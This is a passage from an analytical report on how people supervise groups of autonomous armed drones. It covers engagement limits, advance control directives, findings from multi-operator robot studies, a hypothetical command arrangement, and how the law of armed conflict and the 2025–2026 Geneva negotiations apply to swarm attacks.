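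Limits on target type depend on how well the software can recognise that type. "Only radars that are transmitting" is a fairly clear category because the robot can detect the signal. But if the software sometimes confuses rocket launchers with delivery trucks, a robot limited to rocket launchers could attack a truck without detecting that it had broken the limit.

Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage from a repeated error, but a group can exceed a shared limit by accident. Suppose two armed drones are allowed two engagements between them. If they lose contact with each other, each may still count both as available, and together they could carry out four. The supervisor can prevent this by allowing each drone only one engagement, but a drone that has used its own then can't use the other's.

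None of these limits corrects a mistake. A robot that misidentifies a bus as a target can still attack it if the bus is inside the area, the attack falls within the permitted time and the robot has not used up its allowance.

### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such limits in a formal document called an advance control directive. It is modeled on medicine's advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander likewise decides in advance what autonomous systems may do while nobody can intervene, and accepts responsibility for it.

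The directive would describe the system and its weak points, the terrain and weather it may work in, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, and the records the system must keep. If the system lost contact, it would deliver those records when it returned.

Devitt would have the commander work through possible situations in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and other experts, before signing a form. The simulation would slow down fast systems so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as submarines on long patrols, so that people stayed attentive. For swarms, it would run many risky situations quickly and show people how the results varied. Misleading or incomplete information would undermine the commander's approval, as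 it would a patient's consent.

Planners would also have to decide what the system should not ignore. Devitt asks, for example, whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded ship if doing so would reveal its own position.

One objection is that people can't consent in advance to circumstances they haven't foreseen. Devitt cites much medical evidence that advance care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations can't cover every combination of illness and treatment. The same problem arises in war, which is at least as unpredictable.

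Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited. A commander may be able to authorise only the functions that people can plan for adequately, and the machine won't change its mind or depart from that authorisation.

This answer suits some missions but not others, because limiting what a machine does doesn't limit what happens around it. "Engage a rocket launcher" is the same function in an empty field and beside a school. Building a machine that never departs from its instructions also has both benefits and drawbacks. A doctor or relative can sometimes see that a patient's old instructions no longer fit, but the machine may carry them out anyway.

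The directive could require the machine to hold fire whenever the situation differs from those in the plan, but this would work only if the machine recognised the difference, which it might not. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports with 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it has detected only cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

Duration matters for the same reason. Suppose an event that would change the commander's decision, such as a bus stopping near the target, happens at random once every 40 minutes on average. The chance that no such event has happened is 78 percent after ten minutes, but only 5 percent after two hours. A directive for a busy town would have to expire within minutes, while one for an empty stretch of sea could reasonably last much longer.

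## What happens when several people share the supervision?

A supervisor who needs 18 seconds to judge a doubtful engagement can't stop two that start at the same moment. Two supervisors can, as long as they don't both turn to the same robot. Extra people therefore help only if they divide the work well, and each way of dividing it has a weak point:

| Each person has | Workload | Awareness | Who may stop what |
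|---|---|---|---|
| Certain robots | Uneven if one person's robots find more | Good for their own robots, poor for the rest | Clear until software moves a task to someone else's robot |
| A place | Uneven if the action moves to one side | Good for the surroundings, poor beyond the boundary | Clear until a target crosses the boundary |
| A function, such as navigation, sensors or the use of force | One person may be idle while another is overloaded | Nobody may see the whole situation of any one robot | Clear for force, but a navigation order can also affect an attack |
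| A share of one queue | Evens out | Broad but shallow | Unclear unless the display shows who is handling what |

### One shared queue or two separate ones?

In the earlier queue example, where each decision takes 45 seconds, twelve robots with a single supervisor wait 405 seconds on average. If two supervisors take six robots each, the wait falls to 37 seconds. If both draw on one queue for all twelve, it falls to 11 seconds:

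wait = 45 seconds × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

Each supervisor is busy 45% of the time (ρ = 0.45). The shared queue is faster because, with separate queues, one supervisor can be idle while robots wait for the other.

But a supervisor who takes whichever robot comes next has to find out what it has been doing. If this adds more than about 11 seconds to each decision, the robots get answers sooner when each supervisor has a separate queue.

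*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs of people who shared control of 24 simulated robots with pairs who took 12 each. The robots searched a building for disaster victims, along routes that people plotted by hand. The pairs who divided the robots searched a larger area but did not find more victims.

In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien studied 30 pairs of people who shared all the robots and could organise themselves as they liked. When people plotted the routes, nine of 15 pairs split the robots between them. When the robots planned their own routes, three of 15 did so, and eight controlled all the robots jointly. The pairs who controlled the robots jointly found more victims and marked their positions more accurately.

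Part of that advantage probably came from the robots, since most of the pairs using joint control had robots that planned their own routes. When the analysis accounted for this, the strategies still differed in victims found per square metre, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The pairs also chose their own strategy, so better pairs may have preferred joint control.

Sharing robots also caused confusion. When people shared robots, they deleted nearly half of the marks they made, compared with about 16 percent when each person had their own. A wrong mark does little harm in a rescue exercise, but in a weapon system it could be a target label that an armed drone acts on before anyone deletes it.

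In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared the arrangements again, with 24 pairs of people and robots that navigated on their own. Pairs who shared the robots and pairs who split them did about equally well at finding victims. Those who shared reported a lower workload, mainly because the busier member of each pair had less to do. They also talked more, for about three minutes per 25-minute session compared with less than one minute for pairs who split the robots. Among pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors.

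Gao and colleagues then simulated a pair in which one person took up to six times as long as usual over each task. When each person had their own robots, the slow person was busy about three times as long as their partner, compared with one and a half times when they shared the robots. But sharing also lets someone leave the work to a colleague. In the simulation, giving each person their own robots divided the work more fairly when one partner made little effort and requests came evenly from all the robots.

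### What a second person adds

*Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) studied whether adding a second person doubles the result. Sixteen people working alone and 16 pairs directed simulated bomb-disposal robots. Half of them had six robots that searched five buildings for bombs and needed close steering. The other half had the same six plus eight more that swept the ground for mines largely by themselves.

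In the bombs-only task, a person alone found 5 bombs on average in 20 minutes, and a pair found about 7. Whetten and colleagues attribute the pair's lower number of bombs per person to task saturation, the point at which using more robots no longer improves the result. With only five buildings to search, extra robots had little to do. But the experiment was small, and the difference in bombs per person was not statistically significant.

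In the other task, a person alone found 28 of the 65 mines and a pair found about 30. The proposed explanation is task diffusion, meaning that a task gets harder and less relevant the longer people work on it. Most of the mines lay near the entrances to the buildings. Once people had cleared those, the rest were scattered and mattered less. In the search for a rocket launcher, a second supervisor may likewise add little after the scouts have checked the likely hiding places.

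Working in pairs did leave each person with more attention to spare. In the harder task, members of pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and felt less time pressure. For someone supervising weapons, that spare attention may matter more than a faster search.

Whetten and colleagues studied this spare capacity in a simulation with a fan-out of ten robots per person. People got the best results when they used only half their capacity, because they could return to a robot before it got worse. Two people with five robots each did better than one person with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for the effort of communicating.

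The size of this benefit depends on a generous assumption. With the simulation's settings, each robot performs at only a tenth of its best when the person supervising it is fully occupied, so extra attention can improve that greatly. The simulation also left out errors and any loss in performance from switching between robots.

### Fixed roles and knowing what a colleague is doing

Many of the pairs in the bomb-disposal experiment specialised without being told to. The member who found more mines averaged 26, while their partner averaged 4. Pairs in which one person used many more mine-sweepers than the other found more mines. That doesn't prove that specialising helped, because a pair that hardly used its mine-sweepers would show little difference in use between partners and would also find few mines.

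In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) compared fixed and free roles. Fourteen pairs of people used eight small real robots to push two objects into position. With fixed roles, one person moved the objects across the field and the other put them exactly in place. The first person had much less to do and was easily distracted. With free roles, whoever finished early helped the other.

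The median time was 7.9 minutes with free roles and 10.6 with fixed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fixed roles also restricted the controls each person could use, and this may have slowed them down.

A person whose only function is to approve force might have nothing to do for an hour and then have to judge a target without having followed the search. They would be better prepared if they also supervised a few scout robots, but they might then be busy when an engagement required their approval.

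People also need to know what their colleagues are doing. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had nine pairs of people move objects with nine robots under four conditions: partners could talk, see each other's actions on the screen, do both or do neither. The screen showed a log of the partner's latest actions and a red lock on any object the partner had reserved. People said they understood their partner's intentions best when they could talk, and their partner's actions best when they could both talk and use the screen. Scores didn't differ between conditions, possibly because people improved with practice from one round to the next.

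The most recent experiment, in *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026), had 18 pairs wear headsets and search two simulated buildings with three robots. The pairs did about equally well whether they stood around the same virtual map or worked in separate rooms. When they were together, they felt they understood each other better and handed over robots more clearly. But only pairs in the same room could talk, so the shared map may not have been the reason.

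One system prevents conflicting orders with a "lease" on each robot. A free robot appears white on the operators' displays. When someone starts using it, it turns green on their display and red on everyone else's, and nobody else can steer it or give it a task. If the holder stops using it, a colleague can take over. A weapon system would need an exception for stop orders, because a lease that prevented a colleague from stopping a robot would be worse than having no lease.

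### How sharing fails

*Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, 2020) is a doctoral thesis based on eight studies. It lists unbalanced workload, uneven awareness and conflict between operators among the problems of shared supervision. With armed robots, these problems can cause several kinds of failure.

Each person may assume that another is watching. Suppose one attentive supervisor catches 90 percent of wrong targets. Two who check independently and just as carefully would together miss only 1 percent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65 percent, together they would miss about 12 percent (0.35²), more than the 10 percent that one attentive supervisor would miss.

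Two people may also give conflicting orders. The robots in the bomb-disposal experiment obeyed the last order they received, as did Patel and Pinciroli's robots. Suppose one supervisor sees civilians and orders an armed drone to hold fire, and a second later a colleague who hasn't noticed them orders it to attack again. Under that rule, the drone resumes the attack. A stop order therefore has to outrank all others until somebody deliberately lifts it.

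Supervisors can lack context when they take over a robot. In some of Gao and colleagues' sessions, software moved people to a randomly chosen robot once they had spent 35 seconds on one. Among pairs with separate robots, people took an average of 129 seconds to mark a victim who had come into view when the software forced these switches, compared with 88 seconds when it only suggested moving on. The researchers suspect that people needed time to work out the new robot's situation. Someone who takes over from another supervisor may lack even more context, because they never saw what that person saw. They may not know, for example, that Scout 4's "identification" of a truck started from a label it had copied.

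Software could trigger such handovers itself. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) proposes a controller that monitors people's mental state and changes how many robots each supervises. Such a controller should never transfer an armed robot between supervisors during an engagement.

Finally, a supervisor may watch a robot without knowing what is happening elsewhere in the mission. For example, the supervisor of an armed drone might see a launcher in an empty street through its camera. The commander can't see the launcher but knows that a friendly patrol will turn into that street in a minute. Neither has all the information needed to decide what to do.

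### Four people and twelve drones

Suppose a mission commander, two supervisors and a legal adviser run the search for the rocket launcher. A main road divides the district, and each supervisor has four scouts, a relay and an armed drone on one side of it. In this hypothetical arrangement, every engagement needs a person's approval:

| Person | Information | Authority over force |
|---|---|---|
| Mission commander | The purpose of the mission, friendly troops, events on both sides of the road | Assigns authority to the supervisors and can withdraw it; can stop any engagement |
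| West supervisor | Live video and the state of the western drones | Approves engagements in the west; can stop any engagement |
| East supervisor | Live video and the state of the eastern drones | Approves engagements in the east; can stop any engagement |
| Legal adviser | The rules of engagement and known protected places, such as hospitals | Approves nothing; can stop any engagement |

The commander and the adviser mark friendly troops and protected places on a shared map, so the supervisors don't have to ask about each one.

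A western scout finds a truck. The West supervisor recognises the launcher in the video, checks the map and approves the engagement. Before the armed drone arrives, the truck crosses the road into the east, and the approval lapses because West has no authority there. West tells East what the target is, how the scouts identified it and what remains doubtful. East repeats this, looks at the video and accepts the handover. Until East accepts, West keeps watching the truck and nobody can approve an attack on it.

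East is about to approve the engagement when the adviser stops it because there is a clinic next to the truck. East thinks the clinic has closed. The stop remains in force while a scout takes another look. If East and the adviser still disagree, the commander decides whether to lift the stop, provided the law allows the attack. If the commander lifts it, East still has to approve the engagement. The commander can't order the drone to fire over East's refusal, because East has the live picture and the commander has only a map.

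What happens when people lose contact depends on who is missing:

- If a supervisor loses contact with an armed drone, the drone disarms.
- If a supervisor loses contact with the commander, the search continues, but the authority to approve force expires after two minutes. By then the supervisor's information about friendly troops is too old.
- If the adviser drops out, the supervisors can approve only engagements that the adviser's earlier advice clearly covers.
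- If the supervisors can't reach each other, they can't hand over a target. Nobody may engage one that crosses the road unless the commander passes on the information and East accepts it.

Some evidence supports letting the search continue without the commander. Grosh and Goodrich (2020), in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, simulated four supervisors whose swarms each had to choose a different site. When messages travelled quickly, a leader who assigned the sites nearly always achieved the best result the available information allowed. As delays grew, teams with a leader failed abruptly. A team without a leader, whose members claimed sites and told each other, got worse more gradually and did slightly better in some of the poorer conditions. However, the supervisors were software, and most differences at particular settings were not statistically significant.

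The same freedom would be dangerous with armed robots. If messages are slow, two supervisors can claim the same target before either hears from the other. In a search, this wastes a few scouts' time, but a second drone strike could hit people who have come to help the wounded.

### What the safeguards cost in time

If only one supervisor at a time holds authority over force in each place, a free supervisor can't approve an engagement for a busy one. In the queue example, this raises the wait from 11 seconds to 37. The commander can transfer authority to the free supervisor, but that requires a handover.

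It takes a second or two per claim to show on every display who owns each robot and who holds authority over force. Longer delays occur when someone claims a robot and then turns to something else. Adekoya and colleagues solve this with leases, which let the next person take an inactive robot. Authority over force should instead return to the commander, who then has to reassign it, because the next person may not know what they are taking on.

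An acknowledged handover might take 30 seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 300 metres. East can save most of that time by starting to watch the truck while it is still approaching the road, but two supervisors are then watching the same truck.

Giving everyone the right to stop an engagement adds no delay when nobody objects, whereas requiring four people to approve each engagement in turn, at 45 seconds each, would take three minutes. However, it leads to more unnecessary stops. If each person independently stops 2 percent of justified engagements by mistake, the four together stop about 8 percent. If it takes two minutes to check and lift a stop, the average delay is about nine seconds per justified engagement. But when a missile will arrive in 20 seconds, a stop that takes two minutes to lift leaves the people under attack undefended. The four would have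 to agree beforehand who may stop a defensive engagement.

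## What do existing law and proposed rules require when a group of robots attacks?

In the four-person arrangement for the launcher search, the commander can lift the legal adviser's stop only if the law allows the attack. The law of armed conflict regulates attacks, whatever weapon the attacker uses, and has no rules written for groups of robots. Applying it to twelve drones therefore means working out what counts as an attack, who decides on it and when.

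### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 48, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. This principle is called distinction. Articles 51 and 52 apply it by prohibiting attacks on civilians and civilian objects, as well as indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that armed forces cannot direct at a specific military objective.

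An object is a military objective under article 52 only if it passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher passes the first test by its nature, but a delivery truck passes it only while soldiers use it, for instance to carry ammunition, and may be a civilian object again an hour later.

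The proportionality rule in articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack that kills civilians can be lawful, and one that harms nobody by luck can be unlawful.

Article 57 also requires precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs.

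### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

Article 57 places the duties to verify targets, choose weapons and weigh harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A Swiss reservation limited these duties to officers at battalion level or above until Switzerland withdrew it in 2005. Under Britain's 2004 military manual, anyone with discretion over how an attack proceeds counts as planning or deciding upon it, from a commander-in-chief to a soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. Those who only carry out orders must still cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

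Under the British test, the mission commander who sets the search area and the supervisor who approves an engagement both count as deciding on the attack. A supervisor with only a veto has less discretion but still has the duty to cancel. The engineers who wrote the rule for reassigning targets also influenced the attack, but they did so years earlier without knowing about it, so they fit the phrase poorly. The software itself has no duties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations negotiations on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), puts the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

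The duty to cancel an attack begins when something "becomes apparent", which raises a problem for groups of robots. When a scout's camera records a bus beside the target but no supervisor has that picture on their display, the bus has not become apparent to anyone. If the law required nothing more, an army could reduce its legal duties by showing its supervisors less.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, rejects that conclusion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper dated December 2025 and posted in March 2026. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse anyone from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. An attacker may therefore have to choose a weapon that lets a person step in, or one that isn't autonomous.

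The same reasoning seems to apply to staffing, which the ICRC does not discuss. If one supervisor of twenty robots had no time to look at the bus but a second supervisor was free, it is hard to argue that looking was infeasible.

### States outside the protocol

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. Russia, China, Ukraine and all NATO members except the United States and Türkiye have. States outside it must still follow customary law, the practices that states generally observe because they regard them as legally binding. The ICRC's list of customary rules includes distinction, proportionality and each of the main precautions. The United States accepts these principles but has disputed how the ICRC compiled the list.

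If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, the protocol presumes that it is civilian. The ICRC describes the general rule less strictly, as an assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. If a drone estimates a 55 percent chance that a truck carries a launcher, an attack on the truck should fail either test, but the answer is clearer under the protocol.

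Non-parties also try to keep new texts from becoming customary law. According to an automatic UN transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September 2026 that accepting the word "must" in the Geneva report did not mean it recognised the passages containing that word as settled customary law.

### One attack or many?

Suppose twelve armed drones carry out six engagements in one night. Lawyers could count these as one attack or six. Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but doesn't specify how many acts make up one attack or when an attack begins.

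The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, but proposes that an autonomous weapon makes a separate attack each time it selects and engages a particular person or object, even if this takes several strikes. All of these attacks would begin at activation, when the weapon stops needing a person. The main reason is that people have to make the legal assessments, and with such a weapon they can only make them beforehand. Landmines offer a precedent, because several of the rules on them apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

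| | One attack | Separate attacks, each starting when the weapon picks a target | Separate attacks, all starting at activation (ICRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Weighed for the whole night | Weighed for each target | Weighed for each target, including its contribution to a wider attack |
| Moment of decision | At launch | At each selection | At activation, for every strike that might follow |
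| Checking the facts | Before launch, then a duty to cancel | Afresh for each target | Before activation, then throughout as far as feasible |

The ICRC's answer has the odd consequence that a commander learns only afterwards how many attacks, if any, an activation began. Its practical benefit is that the duty to cancel applies during the whole flight, not just in the seconds after a drone has picked a target.

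Whether a strike is proportionate depends heavily on whether lawyers count it as a separate attack or as part of a larger one. Suppose six enemy radars cover overlapping areas, and a strike on the sixth will probably kill two people in a nearby house. Destroying that radar alone gains little, because the others cover the gap, but destroying all six opens the airspace. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they assess military advantage for an attack as a whole, and the United States does the same. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those against a single air-defence system, as long as the whole attack has defined limits. The attacker must still assess each strike, but may count its contribution to the whole attack as military advantage.

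Pooling unrelated strikes could hide an unlawful attack. Suppose the drones are sent to destroy five unrelated military trucks. Four are in empty fields. The fifth is next to a school, and striking it will probably kill ten children. The average is two deaths per truck, but the low risk to civilians in the other four strikes doesn't justify the fifth.

Assessing each strike by itself can also miss harm that the strikes cause together. Suppose a hospital is supplied by three power lines, and a military vehicle stands beside each one. Destroying one vehicle cuts only one line, but destroying all three leaves the hospital without power. The ICRC includes such indirect harm in the assessment if it is reasonably foreseeable. But if three supervisors each approve one strike, they may all fail to foresee the harm, so somebody has to assess the strikes together.

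Article 51 also prohibits a bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. An attacker may count what several linked strikes achieve together, but may not bombard the streets between the targets as if they were all one target.

When a person must decide also depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole night is one attack, the commander decides at launch and the supervisors only have to cancel when something goes wrong. If every selection of a target starts a new attack, a person has to decide each time, so the weapon must wait for approval. On the ICRC's reading, the commander decides at activation but must consider every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any time until the drones shut down. A commander could realistically do that for one drone over empty sea for ten minutes, but hardly for twelve over a town for two hours.

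None of these readings includes a rule for how often people must check the facts. In the earlier example of a bus that might stop near a target, the chance that nothing had changed after ten minutes was 78 percent. If twelve drones wait near twelve such targets, the chance that nothing has changed at any of them in that time is 5 percent (0.78¹²). A commander who checks only at launch will almost certainly have outdated information about at least one target.

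Rechecking all twelve targets at 45 seconds each takes nine minutes, so the first check is old by the time the last is done. Checking each target just before its engagement is better. This also limits how many engagements a group can make at once, because a supervisor can check only one target at a time.

### A target that passes to another robot

Suppose a supervisor approves an attack on the rocket launcher by one armed drone, but the drone crashes on the way. Software then passes the target to the other armed drone, which arrives eight minutes later.

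The launcher is still a military objective, but the other facts behind the approval may have changed. If no scout kept the truck in view, the second drone may have found a different truck. A bus may have stopped beside the launcher. The second drone may also carry a larger warhead. If its dangerous radius is 30 metres instead of 15, it endangers four times the area. With one civilian per 500 square metres, the expected number of civilians within that radius rises from 1.4 to 5.7, which could change whether the attack is proportionate.

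If the two drones' engagements count as one attack, the supervisor's approval arguably still covers the second drone. But the supervisor chose the first drone's weapon to limit harm, and nobody has made that choice for the second. If the second drone's engagement is a new attack, somebody has to decide again. On the ICRC's reading, the commander should have considered the swap before activating the drones, because software designed to reassign targets makes reassignment foreseeable. With two armed drones and ten possible targets, the commander would have to consider 20 combinations of weapon and place.

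To satisfy all three readings, a rule could end the approval whenever the weapon changes or the group loses sight of the target, and require the second drone to wait for a new approval.

A reassignment can also change who chooses the target. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva negotiations recorded the negotiators' understanding that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system selects within it, the system counts as an autonomous weapon. So a person has chosen the target if the second drone goes after the same truck that the supervisor saw, but the software chooses if the drone searches around the last known position for anything that resembles a launcher.

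### What does a weapons review cover?

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires these reviews for autonomous weapons.

Legal reviewers could examine a single robot, the coordinating software or the whole group. Examining one drone can show whether its warhead is lawful and how often its camera mistakes a bus for a launcher, but not whether a wrong label would spread to the other drones. Examining only the software isn't enough either, because the same rule for assigning targets may work well with one camera and badly with another. Commanders use the group as a whole, and the phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include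 the way its robots work together.

A group's composition changes as it loses drones. A group of eight scouts, two relays and two armed drones can shrink to any of 79 smaller groups (9 × 3 × 3 combinations, minus the full group and the one with no drones left). Reviewers can't examine each in depth, but they could approve the group on conditions, for example that no drone may engage once fewer than two scouts or no relays are left. Reviewers also need realistic situations to work through. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by UNIDIR, contains some for air, land and sea.

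According to the ICRC, states must repeat the review when a modification changes how a weapon functions or what effects it has. This includes changes that machine-learning software makes to how it selects targets. The December draft from Geneva recommended a review for modifications with a "significant impact" on those functions. That would include a new rule for passing on targets, but not a new colour for the battery warning.

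Updates can also go wrong when only part of a group receives them. Suppose the old software marks a target "confirmed" after one scout identifies it, while the new software requires two. Each version could pass review on its own. But in a mixed group, an armed drone with the new software could receive a "confirmed" mark from a drone with the old software and wrongly treat the target as identified by two scouts. Reviewers of an update should therefore either assess mixed groups or forbid them.

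The ICRC considers reviews essential but not sufficient, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require. Two conscientious reviewers in different countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same group of robots.

### The ICRC's case against some swarms

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit all others to targets that are military by nature and to situations without civilians, and limit how long, how widely and how often they could strike. People would have to be able to supervise and deactivate them as far as feasible.

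The ICRC's strongest objection to swarms is that they are hard to predict. Complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, so people can forecast their performance only as a range of probabilities. The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate such a swarm's effects well enough to direct it or limit what it does. It concludes that swarms of this kind, if they use machine learning, would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere.

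That conclusion is too broad in one respect. Artillery shells also land according to probabilities, and gunners may lawfully fire them because they know roughly how far the shells scatter. A swarm should be judged the same way, by whether its users know the range of possible outcomes and whether that range is narrow enough. For example, a swarm might follow unpredictable paths over an empty stretch of sea but be able to strike only radars that are transmitting. Its effects could still be limited enough for a commander to assess. The ICRC's objection is much stronger if the interaction between drones also determines what they identify as a target.

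The focus on machine learning is also too narrow, because Reynolds's simulated birds and the scouts that crowded around a crane showed emergent behaviour without it. Elsewhere the ICRC describes "certain swarm technologies" as likely to be unpredictable, a position that is easier to defend.

The second objection concerns attacks on people. The law prohibits attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A soldier raising their hands and one lifting a rifle may look similar to a sensor. If a swarm that cannot tell them apart attacks a platoon, the ICRC expects it to strike people who have already stopped fighting, and possibly to leave nobody alive. The objection is stronger for larger swarms, because soldiers wounded by a lone drone may have a chance to surrender, whereas in a swarm eleven more drones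 may arrive within seconds.

The proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would exclude many difficult cases, such as a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning, but it would not solve the problem of recognition. The ICRC argues that objects that are military by nature are typically much easier to tell apart from civilian ones. This is true of warships and tanks, but a truck-mounted rocket launcher, which is also military by nature, can look like a delivery truck when it is covered with a tarpaulin.

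### Must a person judge each engagement?

Another reading of article 57 is that it requires a result, not a human judgement at each engagement. On this view, the law protects civilians from harm, and either a person or software may verify the target. If software makes fewer mistakes than people do, using it would itself be a precaution.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a 2025 consultation in Geneva at which the chair asked states whether the law always requires people to control a system directly while it selects and engages targets, or whether they can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Türkiye has since said that references to human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

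The article's text gives this view some support. It doesn't require anyone to look at a target just before an engagement, and the word "feasible" allows for weapons that move too fast for that. Gunners have long fired at targets they couldn't see. If the law required a new human decision for each engagement, nobody could lawfully defend against twelve missiles arriving together, because there wouldn't be time to make twelve decisions.

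Article 57 covers how an attacker decides to fire as well as what happens afterwards. Someone who fires without checking breaks it even if the shell lands in an empty field, while taking every feasible precaution may be enough to comply even if civilians die. Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" also means weighing lives against military advantage, and there is no measurable result that software could be trained to match. For a narrow class of cases, a person rather than the software can make that judgement in advance, for example by forbidding any attack when a civilian is within 200 metres.

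The argument from results also supports supervision. Suppose software picks a wrong target in 10 engagements out of 1,000, and a supervisor with enough time would stop five of them. If having that supervisor is feasible, an attacker who cares about results has to provide one. Evidence is needed to know how many errors a supervisor catches, and in several of the experiments on transparency, people given more information were no better at rejecting wrong advice. An army that relies on a supervisor's veto should therefore measure how many errors it prevents.

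The ICRC doesn't demand a human decision at every engagement either. It accepts judgement at activation if the limits are strict enough for a person to assess every possible strike. But it insists that advance instructions are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the duty to cancel an attack continues. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much one advance judgement can cover than about whether people may judge in advance. The ICRC's position is more convincing for groups operating where conditions change, because the assumptions behind an advance judgement fail more often as the number of robots and the flight time increase. For a short defence against missiles, the other view works about as well.

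### The draft rules from Geneva

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, along with the drafts and working papers.

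The draft of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said that states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, even through learning. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The draft gave no figures, so a state could set a time limit of ten minutes or ten hours.

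The wording changed several times before adoption. In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed that the text still listed limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements. But the text no longer restricted attacks to targets that are military by nature, a change the ICRC had objected to in August in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

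Two days after Docherty spoke, the chair also removed a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" might have weakened existing duties. The following week, the chair presented the adopted report and said that it required human judgement and control and specified how people exercise them.

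The December draft did not make clear whether its limits applied to each robot or to the whole group. Suppose a system may make two engagements, within 30 minutes and inside four square kilometres. Twelve armed drones could make two engagements in total if they count as one system, but 24 engagements over 48 square kilometres if each drone counts separately. In the second case, the commander could also keep the operation going for six hours by launching one drone every half hour.

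The wording of the draft by the GGE on LAWS supported treating the group as one system. It defined an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and other technology that work as a unit to identify, select and engage targets without an operator. In the search for the launcher, the scouts identify it, the planning software selects it and an armed drone engages it, so no single robot does all three. If each robot were a separate system, a group that finds and attacks targets by itself might contain no autonomous weapon at all, which can't be what the drafters intended. The limits proposed in the draft also applied to "the scale of the operation" rather than to each machine's part in it.

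Counting by group also has a loophole, because a commander could divide twelve drones into six groups of two and get six allowances. A clearer rule would apply the limits to all robots that share target data or a mission, and also limit each robot, so that the group stays within its limits if its members lose contact.

### The decision of November 2026

In November 2026, the convention's review conference agreed to hold more talks but made no firm commitment to restrict these weapons, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

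CNA's version, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), adds that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. It attributes the weak wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks will continue, but states have not agreed what kind of document they should produce.

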